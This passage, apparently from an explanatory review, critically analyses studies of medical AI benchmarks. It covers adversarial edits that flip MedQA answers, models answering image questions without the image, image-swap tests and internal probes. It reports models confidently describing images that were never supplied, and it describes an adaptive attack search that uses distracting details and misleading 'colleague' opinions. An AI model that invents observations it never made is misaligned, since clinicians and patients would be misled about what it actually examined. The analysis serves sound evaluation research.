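Some of the added details may be relevant. In the main example from Ness and colleagues, a six-year-old boy has sickle cell disease. GPT-4 added that his family was poor and used herbal remedies, but also that his parents came from a region where haemoglobin C (another inherited variant) is common, and that a sibling had alpha-thalassaemia. The model being tested then changed its answer to haemoglobin C. Ness and colleagues themselves say that the family history makes the wrong options more likely. The question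 also mentions a picture of the boy's haemoglobin test, which could have settled the diagnosis but is missing from the text. The new answer was still wrong, since the question describes sickle-shaped cells, but the model was not responding to a stereotype alone.

The other problem is that the target models answered with some randomness, so an answer could change on a second try without any edit. To check individual cases, Ness and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 control edits of the same length and structure as the attack. In one of these, the boy's parents were researchers and he was well nourished. They calculated the share of control edits that changed the target's probability of answering correctly at least as much as the attack had.

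In the sickle cell case, none of the 30 control edits had as large an effect as the supposedly misleading edit. In the other cases, the shares of control edits that did were 10%, 16%, 50% and 63% (the paper mentions four cases but gives five values). Even the sickle cell result is weak evidence. If all five misleading edits had been no more effective than control edits, there would still be about a 15% chance of at least one having a larger effect than all 30 of its controls.

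Repeated attempts also change what a failure rate means. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of flipping its answer on any one variant of a question, independently of the other variants. Given one random variant of each of 100 questions, it flips about five answers. If researchers try ten variants of each question and count the question as failed when any of them flips the answer, the chance of failure is

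1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

so about 40 of the 100 questions fail. The model is the same, and it still answers 95% of all the variants correctly.

If the answers to the same five questions changed under every variant, ten attempts would find only those five. But a search that learns from earlier answers can find more than 40, because it picks the variants most likely to change the answer. Its result shows whether the search can find a damaging edit within the allowed number of attempts. That is useful to know about a system that people may try to manipulate, but it doesn't predict how often the system will fail when a patient happens to mention something irrelevant.

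### The 94% result

Pan and colleagues used an adaptive search to test 16 models released between 2024 and mid-2025. For each model, they took 100 MedQA questions that it had answered correctly. A program based on o3 altered each question by choosing among six changes. It could combine changes in later rounds, and it stopped when the model gave a wrong answer.

| Change | What happens to the question | Correct response |
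|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | NOTA replacement | Choose the new option |
| Question inversion | "Most likely" becomes "not the most likely" | Choose every other option |
| Impossible value | One number becomes impossible, with an option that says so | Choose the new option |
| Narrative distraction | An unrelated detail joins the story | Keep the answer |
| Cognitive bait | Three sentences favour a wrong answer, for instance as a colleague's opinion | Keep the answer |
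| Choice expansion | Extra distractors bring the list to eight or nine options | Keep the answer |

Up to five rounds of this flipped 94% of the answers, a figure that is a median according to the paper's text but a mean according to a figure caption. The most robust model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69% of its questions. When Pan and colleagues ran the test three times on o3, the failure rate averaged 77% and varied by only a few points, so the overall rate does not depend much on chance differences between runs.

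Repeated attempts alone cannot produce totals this high if each round flips only a small share of answers. At 5% per round, five independent rounds would flip only 23% of the answers. Reaching 94% would take about 43% per round, and reaching o4-mini's 69% would take about 21%. The real rates were not constant, since later rounds combined several changes. o4-mini rarely failed at the first attempt, so a single change flips far fewer of its answers than a full search does.

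However, many of the flips have little to do with irrelevant details. Question inversion, the most effective change, flipped an average of 60% of answers on its own. It turns a question with one correct option into one with several, and a model fails if it misses any of them. DeepSeek-R1, for example, chose three correct options but missed another. Pan and colleagues rate the clinical plausibility of inversion as low but argue that failing it shows a lack of real understanding. An incomplete list could equally come from careless handling of an unusual format, as in the Polish exams that required every correct option.

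Throughout the attacks, the prompt stated that more than one option could be correct. This instruction alone had lowered the scores of Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3 by more than 35%. The methods section suggests that the 100 starting questions came from the round with the ordinary instruction. If so, these three models could have failed many of them without any edit to the case.

Some of the altered questions were also faulty. Two physicians reviewed 100 examples of each type of change that could make a question faulty. They accepted 96% of the inverted questions and 97% of those with impossible values, but only 86% of those with extra options. A good model is more likely to miss the marked answer on a faulty question, so a search that stops at the first "wrong" answer will tend to stop at faulty questions. The share of faulty questions among the recorded failures could therefore be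 higher than 14%.

*Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, where several of the researchers work, draws a broader conclusion. It calls high scores on fixed medical exams "an illusion" and describes the models as "easily confused by the slightest conversational detour". The 94% figure does not support the claim about detours, because it combines results for unrelated remarks, inverted questions and missing answers. Unrelated remarks alone flipped fewer answers than inversion did.

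The paper is also inconsistent about cognitive bait, the change that most resembles a patient or colleague pushing a wrong diagnosis. Bait is highly effective on MedQA according to the results section, but ineffective there according to the discussion.

In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues avoided the problems with answer options by altering 192 open-ended health conversations from HealthBench, a test that scores answers against criteria written by physicians. They used only unrelated details, bait and impossible values, with one attempt per case. The six best models each failed more than 70% of the time. This is better evidence of fragility in realistic use, but unlike a patient making a random remark, the attacker picked a criterion the model had met and wrote the edit to make the model miss it.

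To estimate how often ordinary details change an answer, researchers would have to write the edits before seeing any model's answers and give every model the same edits. They would also need to include questions that a model first got wrong, since an edit can turn a wrong answer into a right one. If they counted only initially correct answers, they would miss these gains, and random variation would look like a loss. In Afrasyab's shuffling test, for example, they would have missed all four of GPT-5.5's gains.

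## How often are image questions answered correctly without the image?

Models can answer many medical image questions without the image, though the share varies widely between question sets. In tests by Gu and colleagues, GPT-5 got 83% of the JAMA cases and 68% of the NEJM cases right from the text alone. It also got 38% right on a group of NEJM questions that clinicians thought required the picture, where random guessing would get 20%. Part of this success is because a detailed history can be enough to diagnose the patient. That explains the JAMA results well, but it is a poor explanation for the above-chance score on questions thought to require the picture.

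### Two sets of journal cases with the pictures removed

The study, from Microsoft Research, appeared as a preprint in September 2025. Topol (2026), a co-author, announced in late June 2026 that *Nature Medicine* had published it. His announcement lists Claude 3.5 among the models, but the preprint's result tables do not include it, so the journal version may contain further results.

Gu and colleagues ran six tests. Two of them withhold the image, two alter the answer options, one swaps the image for a picture of another disease, and one examines the reasoning that the models write out. In the simplest, each model answered 1,141 JAMA cases and 743 NEJM cases with and without the images. The preprint gives these accuracies:

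| Model | JAMA, with image | JAMA, text only | NEJM, with image | NEJM, text only | JAMA drop in points | NEJM drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.59% | 82.91% | 80.89% | 67.56% | 3.68 | 13.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.84% | 74.93% | 79.95% | 65.01% | 9.91 | 14.94 |
| o3 | 84.75% | 82.65% | 80.89% | 67.03% | 2.10 | 13.86 |
| o4-mini | 80.46% | 78.44% | 75.91% | 66.49% | 2.02 | 9.42 |
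| GPT-4o | 69.94% | 68.89% | 66.90% | 37.28% | 1.05 | 29.62 |

Without the images, GPT-5 answered a net 42 fewer questions correctly on JAMA and 99 fewer on the smaller NEJM set. Corrected for chance (four options on JAMA, five on NEJM), its accuracy without images was 94% of its accuracy with them on JAMA and 78% on NEJM.

The length of the text probably explains most of the difference. The long JAMA descriptions may include much of what the picture shows, whereas some NEJM cases have almost no text. But the text doesn't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro lost ten points on the JAMA cases and o3 only two, because both models read the same descriptions. Gemini may have relied more on the pictures, or it may have declined to answer more often when they were removed.

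Gu and colleagues also asked clinicians what each benchmark requires. Three board-certified clinicians scored every benchmark from 1 to 3 on each of ten scales, and the median became the rating. One scale asked whether someone could answer correctly without looking at the image, with "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the choices. The clinicians agreed on this scale more than on any other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90. (Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree.)

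The JAMA cases were rated as needing a lot of reasoning but mostly solvable from the text, and the NEJM cases as needing a lot of both reasoning and image reading. Three other benchmarks needed the image but little inference: VQA-RAD (short questions about radiology images), PMC-VQA (figures from medical articles), and MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays). OmniMedVQA, a large mixed set, needed little reasoning or image reading.

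These ratings match the drops on JAMA and NEJM, but each one covers a whole benchmark. An average rating for NEJM doesn't distinguish a case with a full history from a case with none. Gu and colleagues therefore had to select individual questions to find out what models do when the text should not be enough.

### The questions that need the picture

The test used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. Without it, a model that relied on the image should have scored about 20%, or less if it declined to answer.

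| Model | With image | Text only | Share of accuracy kept, raw | Share kept, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 57% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 55% | 36% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 61% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 57% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 7% | Below zero |

GPT-5 got 66 of the 175 image questions right without the images. Random guessing would get about 35 right and hardly ever more than 50, so luck can't explain the result.

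How much of GPT-5's normal performance survived depends on how one treats the lucky answers. The plain ratio is

37.7 / 66.3 = 57%

but it credits the model with the 20% that anyone would get by guessing. Subtracting the chance level from both scores gives

(37.7 − 20) / (66.3 − 20) = 38%

so GPT-5 kept a little over a third of its accuracy above chance. Both figures come from the same answers, and a reader who sees only the 57% will think the picture matters less than it does.

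The clinicians selected questions by judging whether a clinician could answer them from the text, but a model trained on text about far more rare diseases might use a clue in a sentence that seemed uninformative to them. Some of the 66 correct answers could therefore be legitimate inferences.

### Why GPT-4o scored 3.4%

GPT-4o got only six of the 175 questions right without the images, far fewer than random guessing would produce. Gu and colleagues attribute this to refusals. In the examples they print, GPT-4o usually replied that it could not view the image and requested a description, although the prompt instructed it to choose one of the options. In one example, it did choose an option, "subdural hematoma", which was wrong.

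GPT-4o's score allows a rough estimate of how often it declined to answer. If it was right as often as GPT-5 whenever it chose an option, it chose one on about 16 questions. If it was only guessing, it chose one on about 30. In both cases, it declined to answer more than 80% of the questions.

A doctor would want software to decline to answer if it had not received the X-ray, but a ranking by accuracy would put GPT-4o last for doing so. Gu and colleagues' robustness score, which averages five of their tests, treats declining inconsistently. On the 175 questions, their formula penalises only accuracy above 20%, which gives GPT-4o a perfect 1.00 and GPT-5 0.78. On the full JAMA and NEJM sets, it penalises any accuracy lost without the images, which gives GPT-4o 0.88 and GPT-5 0.93 and would give a perfect score to a model that made no use of images.

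Other scoring rules avoid this problem. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from Ashoka University in India. An answer of "I don't know" scores zero, and a confident mistake loses as many points as a confident correct answer gains. This rule changed the ranking of the models. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate, but Claude Fable 5 led on the main score. RadLE 2.0 supplies its images, but the same rule would also suit a test that withholds them. GPT-4o would lose no points for its refusals, and GPT-5 would lose points for its 109 wrong answers if it had given them confidently.

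### Answers about images that do not exist

In *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail to mention that an image is missing. They wrote 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them, with no image attached, to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray".

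On average, the models described details of the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage, and the percentage of replies that contain one the mirage rate. For example, when asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and described its filtering units, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and described its branching fibres.

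How often models answer as if they had seen a missing image depends on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base every statement on the visual evidence, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. A line falsely stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rate sharply. Models detected the missing image more often in the companies' own chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces that software developers use, but this line removed that advantage. A patient whose photo fails to upload in a chat app is therefore probably at less risk than a hospital whose software adds such a line automatically.

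The 60% figure is less precise than it looks. GPT-5, one of the tested models, judged the replies, and it checked only whether a reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. It counted every other reply as a mirage, which would include a general answer that didn't describe any picture. The printed examples clearly show that models invent images, but they can't confirm the exact rate.

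In a further test, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a photo of a mole, 200 times each, without supplying any of the images. The model often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but it named a disease more often. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent treatment. The researchers told the model that an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis". This wording may have pushed it towards naming a disease, though many real patients would ask in much the same way.

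### What it means to keep 70 to 80% of the accuracy

Asadi and colleagues then withheld the images from six established benchmarks. Three are medical: VQA-RAD, MicroVQA (microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level cases with pictures). The other three test general knowledge or the understanding of videos. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them:

retained accuracy = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

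The paper calls the share of accuracy that a model keeps without the images its mirage score. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70% to 80% on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top. The prompts instructed the models to answer from the image, and the multiple-choice prompts required exactly one option, so a model could decline only by breaking its instructions. Accuracy mostly fell when the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for a guess.

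The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the 99% figure and commented that the image "contributed almost nothing". Checking this claim requires knowing the score from guessing alone.

The VQA-RAD test consists of 430 yes/no questions. Suppose a model gets 70% of them right with the images. A coin would get 50%, so a model that tossed one whenever the image was missing would keep 71% of its accuracy without knowing anything. If a real model scored 60% without the images, the ratio would be 86%, but the chance-corrected share would be

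(60 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 50%

Coin flipping may be too low a baseline. If more of the answers are "no" than "yes", a model could beat it by always answering "no".

The distortion is smaller on the two other medical benchmarks, where each question has five options. The paper lists how many questions GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly without images, which is enough to correct their averages.

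| Average of three models | With images | Without images | Share kept, raw | Share kept, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 64.6% | 40.3% | 62% | 46% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 69.7% | 43.7% | 63% | 48% |

Without the images, the models thus kept a little under half of their accuracy above chance. That is still a lot for questions meant to test image reading, but MedXpertQA-MM also describes patients in its text, so some of the correct answers will be sound inferences from the history.

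If the 99% belongs to a medical benchmark, it is almost certainly VQA-RAD, because the figures for the other two are far too low. In that case, correcting for chance would still not show that the images helped much. A model that keeps 99% of its score without the images gained almost nothing from them overall, as The Decoder wrote. But the ratio doesn't show why. If the models scored 85% with the images, the wording of the questions must give most answers away, whereas if they scored 55%, they could barely read the images. The images could also have corrected some answers and made about as many others wrong.

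Asadi and colleagues also claim that for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. On yes/no questions, even random guessing would meet this condition, because it scores 50%, which is more than any gain short of a perfect score. On the other benchmarks, the paper's own counts contradict the claim for Gemini 3 Pro. It got 37.9% of MedXpertQA-MM right without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points, and on MicroVQA it went from 32.1% to 68.8%. The paper may have switched the counts for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. If so, the claim would hold on both benchmarks, and the averages in the table would not change.

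Asadi and colleagues are more careful in the paper's discussion, where they write that they do not claim models never use images. They argue that it is often impossible to tell from a benchmark score whether a model used the images.

### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained a model to answer questions about chest X-rays without seeing them. They started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small, text-only language model with three billion parameters. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more.) The questions came from ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. The researchers removed the images, trained the model on 100,000 of the public questions with their answers, and tested it on questions that ReXVQA's makers had kept private.

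The small model beat every frontier model in the comparison. It also beat the radiologists, who had the X-rays, by more than 10% on average. Contamination is unlikely to explain these results, because Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA and the final test questions were not public.

The model must therefore have learned regularities that the training and test questions share. Asadi and colleagues do not identify them, but one could be how rare each finding is. Suppose a question asks which of four findings is absent from the X-ray. Rare findings are absent from most X-rays, so a model that has seen 100,000 answers could learn which findings are rare and choose one of those. Other regularities may be in the phrasing. Asadi and colleagues mention one possible source, the habits of language models that generate benchmark questions.

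This result shows that ReXVQA leaks many of its answers through the text. The comparison with radiologists is not a fair test of reading X-rays, because the radiologists had not studied 100,000 answered questions from the same source, which would have improved their scores too. The result also does not show that other models score well by exploiting the leaks. The frontier models did worse than the small one, so they cannot have exploited the leaks as fully. Some may have learned some of the patterns if their developers trained them on ReXVQA's public questions, and others may have read the X-rays.

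The six benchmarks in the image-withheld test did not include ReXVQA. Running the frontier models on it without the X-rays would show how well they can answer its questions from the text alone. If they tended to get the same questions right as the small model, even among questions that radiologists find similarly hard, they would probably be using similar cues.

### Where the correct answers come from

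The most innocent explanation for a correct answer without the image is that the patient's history gives enough information, and this is probably true of most of the JAMA results. Clinicians rated those cases as mostly solvable from the text, and four of the five models lost less than four points without the images. As in Buckley and colleagues' erythrasma case, such answers reflect a problem with the question as a test of image reading rather than with the model.

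This explanation can't apply to some of the 175 selected questions, because they don't describe a patient. Gu and colleagues print three that consist only of "What is the diagnosis?" and five options. In one, the options are carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. Without the picture, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini all chose the correct answer, dermatomyositis, a disease of muscle and skin. Gu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the three questions don't show how common it is.

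Models could instead choose the most common disease on the list. Physicians also consider how common a disease is, and doing so would help a great deal on a large set of ordinary X-rays. It works less well on the NEJM questions. In another of the printed examples, the correct answer is pneumatosis cystoides coli, a rare condition in which gas-filled cysts form in the bowel wall. The options also include diverticulosis, which is far more common. Every model chose the rare disease except GPT-4o, which declined to answer.

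How often a disease appears in picture quizzes may matter more. Editors look for striking images, and gas cysts in the bowel make a better puzzle than diverticulosis. A physician who does the NEJM challenge every week might learn to guess in the same way. So 20% may be too low a baseline for GPT-5's 37.7%, and the fairest comparison would be such physicians' score on the same lists of options.

The list of options may also contain clues. If a question writer starts with the correct answer and adds diseases that resemble it, the correct answer will often be the option that has most in common with the others. Balepur and colleagues found that models do better when they can compare the options, even with the question hidden. Gu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they replaced one distractor with an option from another question, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell from 37.7%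 to 33.1%. When they replaced all four, it fell to exactly 20%, the rate expected from random guessing. This suggests that GPT-5 was using something that depended on the original set of options.

Memorisation would produce the same decline. If a question consists only of "What is the diagnosis?", a model could recognise it only by its five options. A model that had read the published case and its answer would no longer be able to match the question to them once the four wrong options were gone. NEJM cases have been online for years, and VQA-RAD's images come from MedPix, a free public database, so models could have memorised both.

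Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the dataset, which is some further evidence that models have learned about these benchmarks. The name may have helped it recall particular questions, or only indicated what kind of answer tends to be right in that dataset. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that naming the dataset did not help models complete the text of written exam questions. Shuffling the options of the 175 questions reduced GPT-5's correct answers without images only from 66 to 56, so memory of answer letters is not the main cause of its result.

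On ReXVQA, the small text-only model learned to beat radiologists on questions it had never seen, so patterns in a benchmark can be enough without memory of the questions. For the NEJM questions, researchers could separate patterns from memory by withholding the images of cases published after a model's training cut-off, much as Liu and colleagues did with new Japanese exams. If accuracy fell to 20% on the new cases, memory would be the likely source of the extra points on the old ones. If it stayed near 38%, the clues would have to be in how the journal selects diseases and writes answer options.

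## Does a model use the image when it has one?

A model that answers a question correctly without its image may still use the image when it has one. A physician who hears that a patient suddenly became breathless might guess pneumothorax, then see fluid on the X-ray and change the diagnosis. Withholding the image measures how good the first guess is, but not whether the examinee would change it after seeing the image. GPT-5 must have used at least some of the images on the 175 NEJM questions that clinicians thought required them, since its accuracy was far higher with them. Researchers have to supply an image, change it, and check whether the answer changes to match to find out how much a model relies on it.

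There is a theoretical reason to expect some neglect. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compared two ideal models, one that uses both the question and the image and one that uses only the question. Developers train a model by reducing its loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answers. The two ideal models differ by

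loss without the image − loss with the image = I(A; V | Q)

where A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. The right-hand side, the conditional mutual information, is the amount by which the image reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the question. If the text gives most answers away, this amount is close to zero, and training hardly rewards the model for looking. That shows only that training permits neglect, and the incentive depends on the questions. Across ten domains, from chest X-rays to scanned documents, Ahmed and colleagues found that the image added between 1 and 77 percentage points of accuracy.

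### New options, with and without the image

Gu and colleagues ran their shuffling and distractor tests on the 175 questions both without and with the images.

| Model | Text only, original | Text only, shuffled | Text only, all distractors replaced | With image, original | With image, shuffled | With image, all distractors replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.7% | 32.0% | 20.0% | 66.3% | 70.9% | 90.9% |
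| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 33.1% | 17.1% | 67.4% | 70.3% | 92.6% |
| o3 | 37.7% | 31.4% | 20.0% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 89.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.7% | 33.7% | 17.1% | 58.9% | 55.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 0.6% | 2.3% | 46.3% | 46.9% | 84.0% |

After the answer options were shuffled, GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right without the images and eight more with them. Gu and colleagues interpret the loss as a sign that models rely on the position of the options, but attribute the gain to random variation or less interference from the distractors. Both changes deserve the same scepticism, because they are nearly the same size and come from the same questions. By McNemar's exact test, the loss is significant only if at most 20 answers switched between right and wrong (15 losses and 5 gains), and the gain only if at most 12 did (10 gains and 2 losses). The preprint gives only the totals, and a model that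 is mostly guessing could easily switch more than 20.

It makes some sense to treat the two results differently, because a model that recognises the disease in the picture doesn't need the order of the options, while a guessing model might rely on it. But the correct answers were spread about evenly over the letters, so a real drop in score would more likely come from memory of the published order than from a preference for certain letters. o4-mini's score without images didn't change, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every model's score dropped.

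The test with replaced distractors is far more informative. When all four distractors came from other questions, no model beat chance without the image, but the same models scored between 84% and 93% with it. The image raised GPT-5's score by 71 percentage points, which is the best evidence in the paper that these models use images.

Gu and colleagues instead stress that the task had become easier and that models may succeed by shallow elimination. Elimination can indeed be shallow, since a photograph of a rash rules out a bowel disease and a brain haemorrhage even for someone who can't recognise dermatomyositis. GPT-5's score of 91% shows that it can tell roughly what a picture is of, but its 66% with the original distractors is a better measure of whether it can tell similar diseases apart.

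When "Unknown" replaced one distractor, GPT-5's accuracy without the images rose from 37.7% to 42.9%. That is about what should happen if the model treats "Unknown" as an empty line. By the chance correction, GPT-5 knew 22% of the answers, and guessing among four options instead of five on the rest would give

0.22 + 0.78 × 0.25 = 42%

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini gained more, about 8.5 points each. o3 lost 3.4 points, although the text describes the gain as consistent across all models.

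### Swapping the image

For the most direct test, Gu and colleagues chose 40 NEJM cases whose answers depend on specific visual features. They replaced each image with one showing a disease listed among the wrong options, so that option became the correct answer. The question and the options stayed the same.

| Model | Original image | Swapped image | Highest possible score if no answer changed |
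|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% | 19.2% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% | 23.3% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% | 63.3% |

The last column follows from the first. A model that ignored the image would repeat its old answers, so every answer that was right before the swap would now be wrong. GPT-5 would then score at most 16.7%. It scored 51.7%, so it must have switched to the new correct answer in at least 35% of the trials, though some of those switches may have been random. GPT-4o made too many mistakes on the original images for its results to support such a conclusion.

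(All the scores are multiples of 1/120, so each case probably counted three times. The printed examples show three substitute images per case.)

Gu and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion from the same numbers. They argue that a model with real visual understanding would revise its answer, and that the drop of more than 30 points shows a brittle reliance on learned pairings of image and label. But a model that fails after the swap may have either kept its old answer, which suggests that it neglected the new image, or misread the new image and chosen a different wrong answer.

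Two of the printed cases contain both kinds of failure. Together they include 30 answers (five models, six swapped images). Of these, 15 are correct, 5 repeat the old answer and 10 name a third disease. Half of those ten came from a single image that was meant to show a cerebral aneurysm. All five models answered Paget disease, which affects bone. Either the models all misread the image in the same way or it does look like Paget disease. The researchers had found the new images with Google Image Search and checked by hand that each one matched its label. The two cases are illustrations and may not be typical, but they suggest that models misread the new images at least as often as they ignored them.

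The swapped images may also have been harder, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. A journal's editors pick pictures that show the disease well, which a search engine doesn't do. The models may also have seen the original pictures with their answers during training. A useful control would replace each original with a new picture of the same disease, keeping the correct answer the same. If GPT-5 fell to about 50% on those as well, the cause would be unfamiliar or less clear pictures. If it stayed near 83%, the drop on the swapped images would more likely come from the conflict with its old answer. Clinicians could also take the swapped version, which would show how many of the new pictures are readable.

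The robustness score in the same paper measures only the size of the drop. GPT-4o therefore gets the maximum on this test and GPT-5 only 0.68, even though GPT-5 got more of the swapped cases right.

Ahmed and colleagues tested image errors that are more likely in a hospital, where a wrong picture would rarely happen to fit one of the listed options. They showed each of 1,000 questions four times: with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray) and an image from a different domain. In the last three cases, the right response was to point out the problem. Before any special training, the ten open models they tested answered 45% to 88% of these invalid inputs as if nothing were wrong.

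A wrong image from the same domain is harder to judge than a missing one. Two people who checked a sample of the answers disagreed on 46 of 140 with a same-domain image, compared with 13 of 140 with a black one. Extra training with examples of invalid images reduced the error rate to between 3% and 18%, and most of the remaining errors involved same-domain images. But the training also made models sometimes decline to answer questions with valid images. One model did so on 3.5% to 25% of the valid questions, depending on the training run.

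### One question, two images

Another way to detect whether a model ignores the image is to ask the same question about two images for which the correct answers differ. Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues (2024) built 176 such pairs for *MediConfusion* from published radiology images. They looked for pairs that a general image program rated as clearly different but that BiomedCLIP, a program trained on medical images and captions, rated as nearly identical. GPT-4 then used the two captions to write a question with two options, one correct for each image. A radiologist revised the questions and removed the poor ones.

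A model earns a point for a pair only if it gets both images right. Tossing a coin for each image would earn the point 25% of the time. The table gives the results for the commercial models.

| | Both images right | Single questions right | Same answer for both images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.5% | 61.9% | 67.0% |
| o1 | 21.6% | 58.0% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.9% | 51.1% | 58.5% |
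| GPT-4o | 18.8% | 56.3% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.5% | 50.9% | 84.1% |
| Coin toss for each image | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Same answer whatever the image | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The abstract states that all available models scored below random guessing, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly above it. Random guessing would score at least that high about one time in ten.

A model can score below 25%, the score expected from coin flips, and still make some use of the images. GPT-4o overlooked the difference between the images in 132 pairs, giving the same answer for both and so getting exactly one right. In the other 44 pairs it changed its answer, and it was right on both images in 33 of them and wrong on both in 11. A model that changed its answer at random would split those pairs about evenly.

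These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Sepehri and colleagues also chose pairs of images that confused a program of the kind many models use to process images, so the results can't show how often a model would overlook the difference between two ordinary X-rays. One finding is still relevant to contamination. All three medical models in the study had been trained on the images and captions, yet one of them, LLaVA-Med, gave the same answer for both images in at least 96% of pairs, however the researchers posed the question. Training on a picture and its caption was evidently not enough for the model to answer a question about it.

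### Guessing, and answering as if the image were there

Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy on questions without their images depended on whether the prompt mentioned that the image was missing, which should not matter if the model can answer without it. They used questions from MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro (a set covering 30 academic subjects). In one condition, they gave the model the usual prompt, which refers to an image, and did not tell it that the image was missing. In the other, they added that "the image has been removed for this question" and asked for a best guess with a reason.

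GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three sets when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better in 23 subjects when it wasn't told that the image was missing, better in 5 when told to guess, and equally well in 2. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the two prompts were equally good.

Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two modes of answering. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from what the question says. In mirage mode, it invents a picture that would fit the question, drawing on patterns in the test that it does not use when guessing. For example, a model faced with the invented question about the breathless woman might describe the sort of X-ray that usually accompanies such a question, and the description could lead it to "pneumothorax". Makers of image tests often find questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess. If Asadi and colleagues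 are right, that check would miss questions that the model can answer only in mirage mode.

However, the experiment doesn't establish two modes, because the added sentences not only mentioned the missing image but also asked for a written reason and told the model to rely on its knowledge. A third prompt could isolate the effect of asking for a reason by doing so without mentioning the missing image. GPT-5.1 may also have refused to answer more often, and counting its refusals would show how much of the drop they explain.

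A model's behavior in two modes without an image also doesn't show what it does when it has one. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model might sometimes answer from an invented picture even when a real one is attached, but its output would look the same whichever picture it used.

### Evidence from inside the models

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the internal activity of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. As a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small, separate program that learns to predict a property of the response from those numbers. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that property.

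The property here was whether a response given with the image was "mirage-like". Nobody can see this directly, so Ben-Levi and colleagues ran each question with and without the image and applied a rule:

- If the two answers matched and their wording was similar, the response counted as mirage-like.
- If the model said without the image that it couldn't answer, the response counted as not mirage-like.
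- If the model answered confidently both times but differently, they left the response out as ambiguous.

GPT-4o-mini also reworded each question four times. Some rewordings changed the label but not the image or the meaning, which provided matched examples for training the probes.

On VQA-RAD, the simplest probes of the models' main layers predicted the label correctly 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen (guessing would give 50%). A program given only the words of the responses was correct 62% and 59% of the time. On MedXpertQA, the probes reached 68% and 57%, and for Ovis the words alone did almost as well (67%). At least on VQA-RAD, then, the activations contain information about the label that the wording doesn't.

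Another type of probe reached 97% and 96% on VQA-RAD, but it may have learned little more than to recognise an admission that the image was missing. Its input was the difference between the activations with the image and those without it, and its label came from comparing the same two responses. In every example of the second kind, one of those responses was such an admission.

The labels are also a poor measure of whether a model ignored the image. Suppose a model infers a pneumothorax from the patient's history, then detects the collapsed lung when given the X-ray and gives the same answer in similar words. The rule would call the second response mirage-like even though the model used the X-ray. The rule also leaves out ambiguous responses, which include those where the image changed the model's answer. When Ben-Levi and colleagues counted the ambiguous responses as mirage-like, the probes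 became much less accurate.

From the differences between question sets, they propose that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the text gives the answer away and the model doesn't need a picture. In the other, it forms a false picture internally and answers from that. They support this with a measure of how much the question's text helps the model:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

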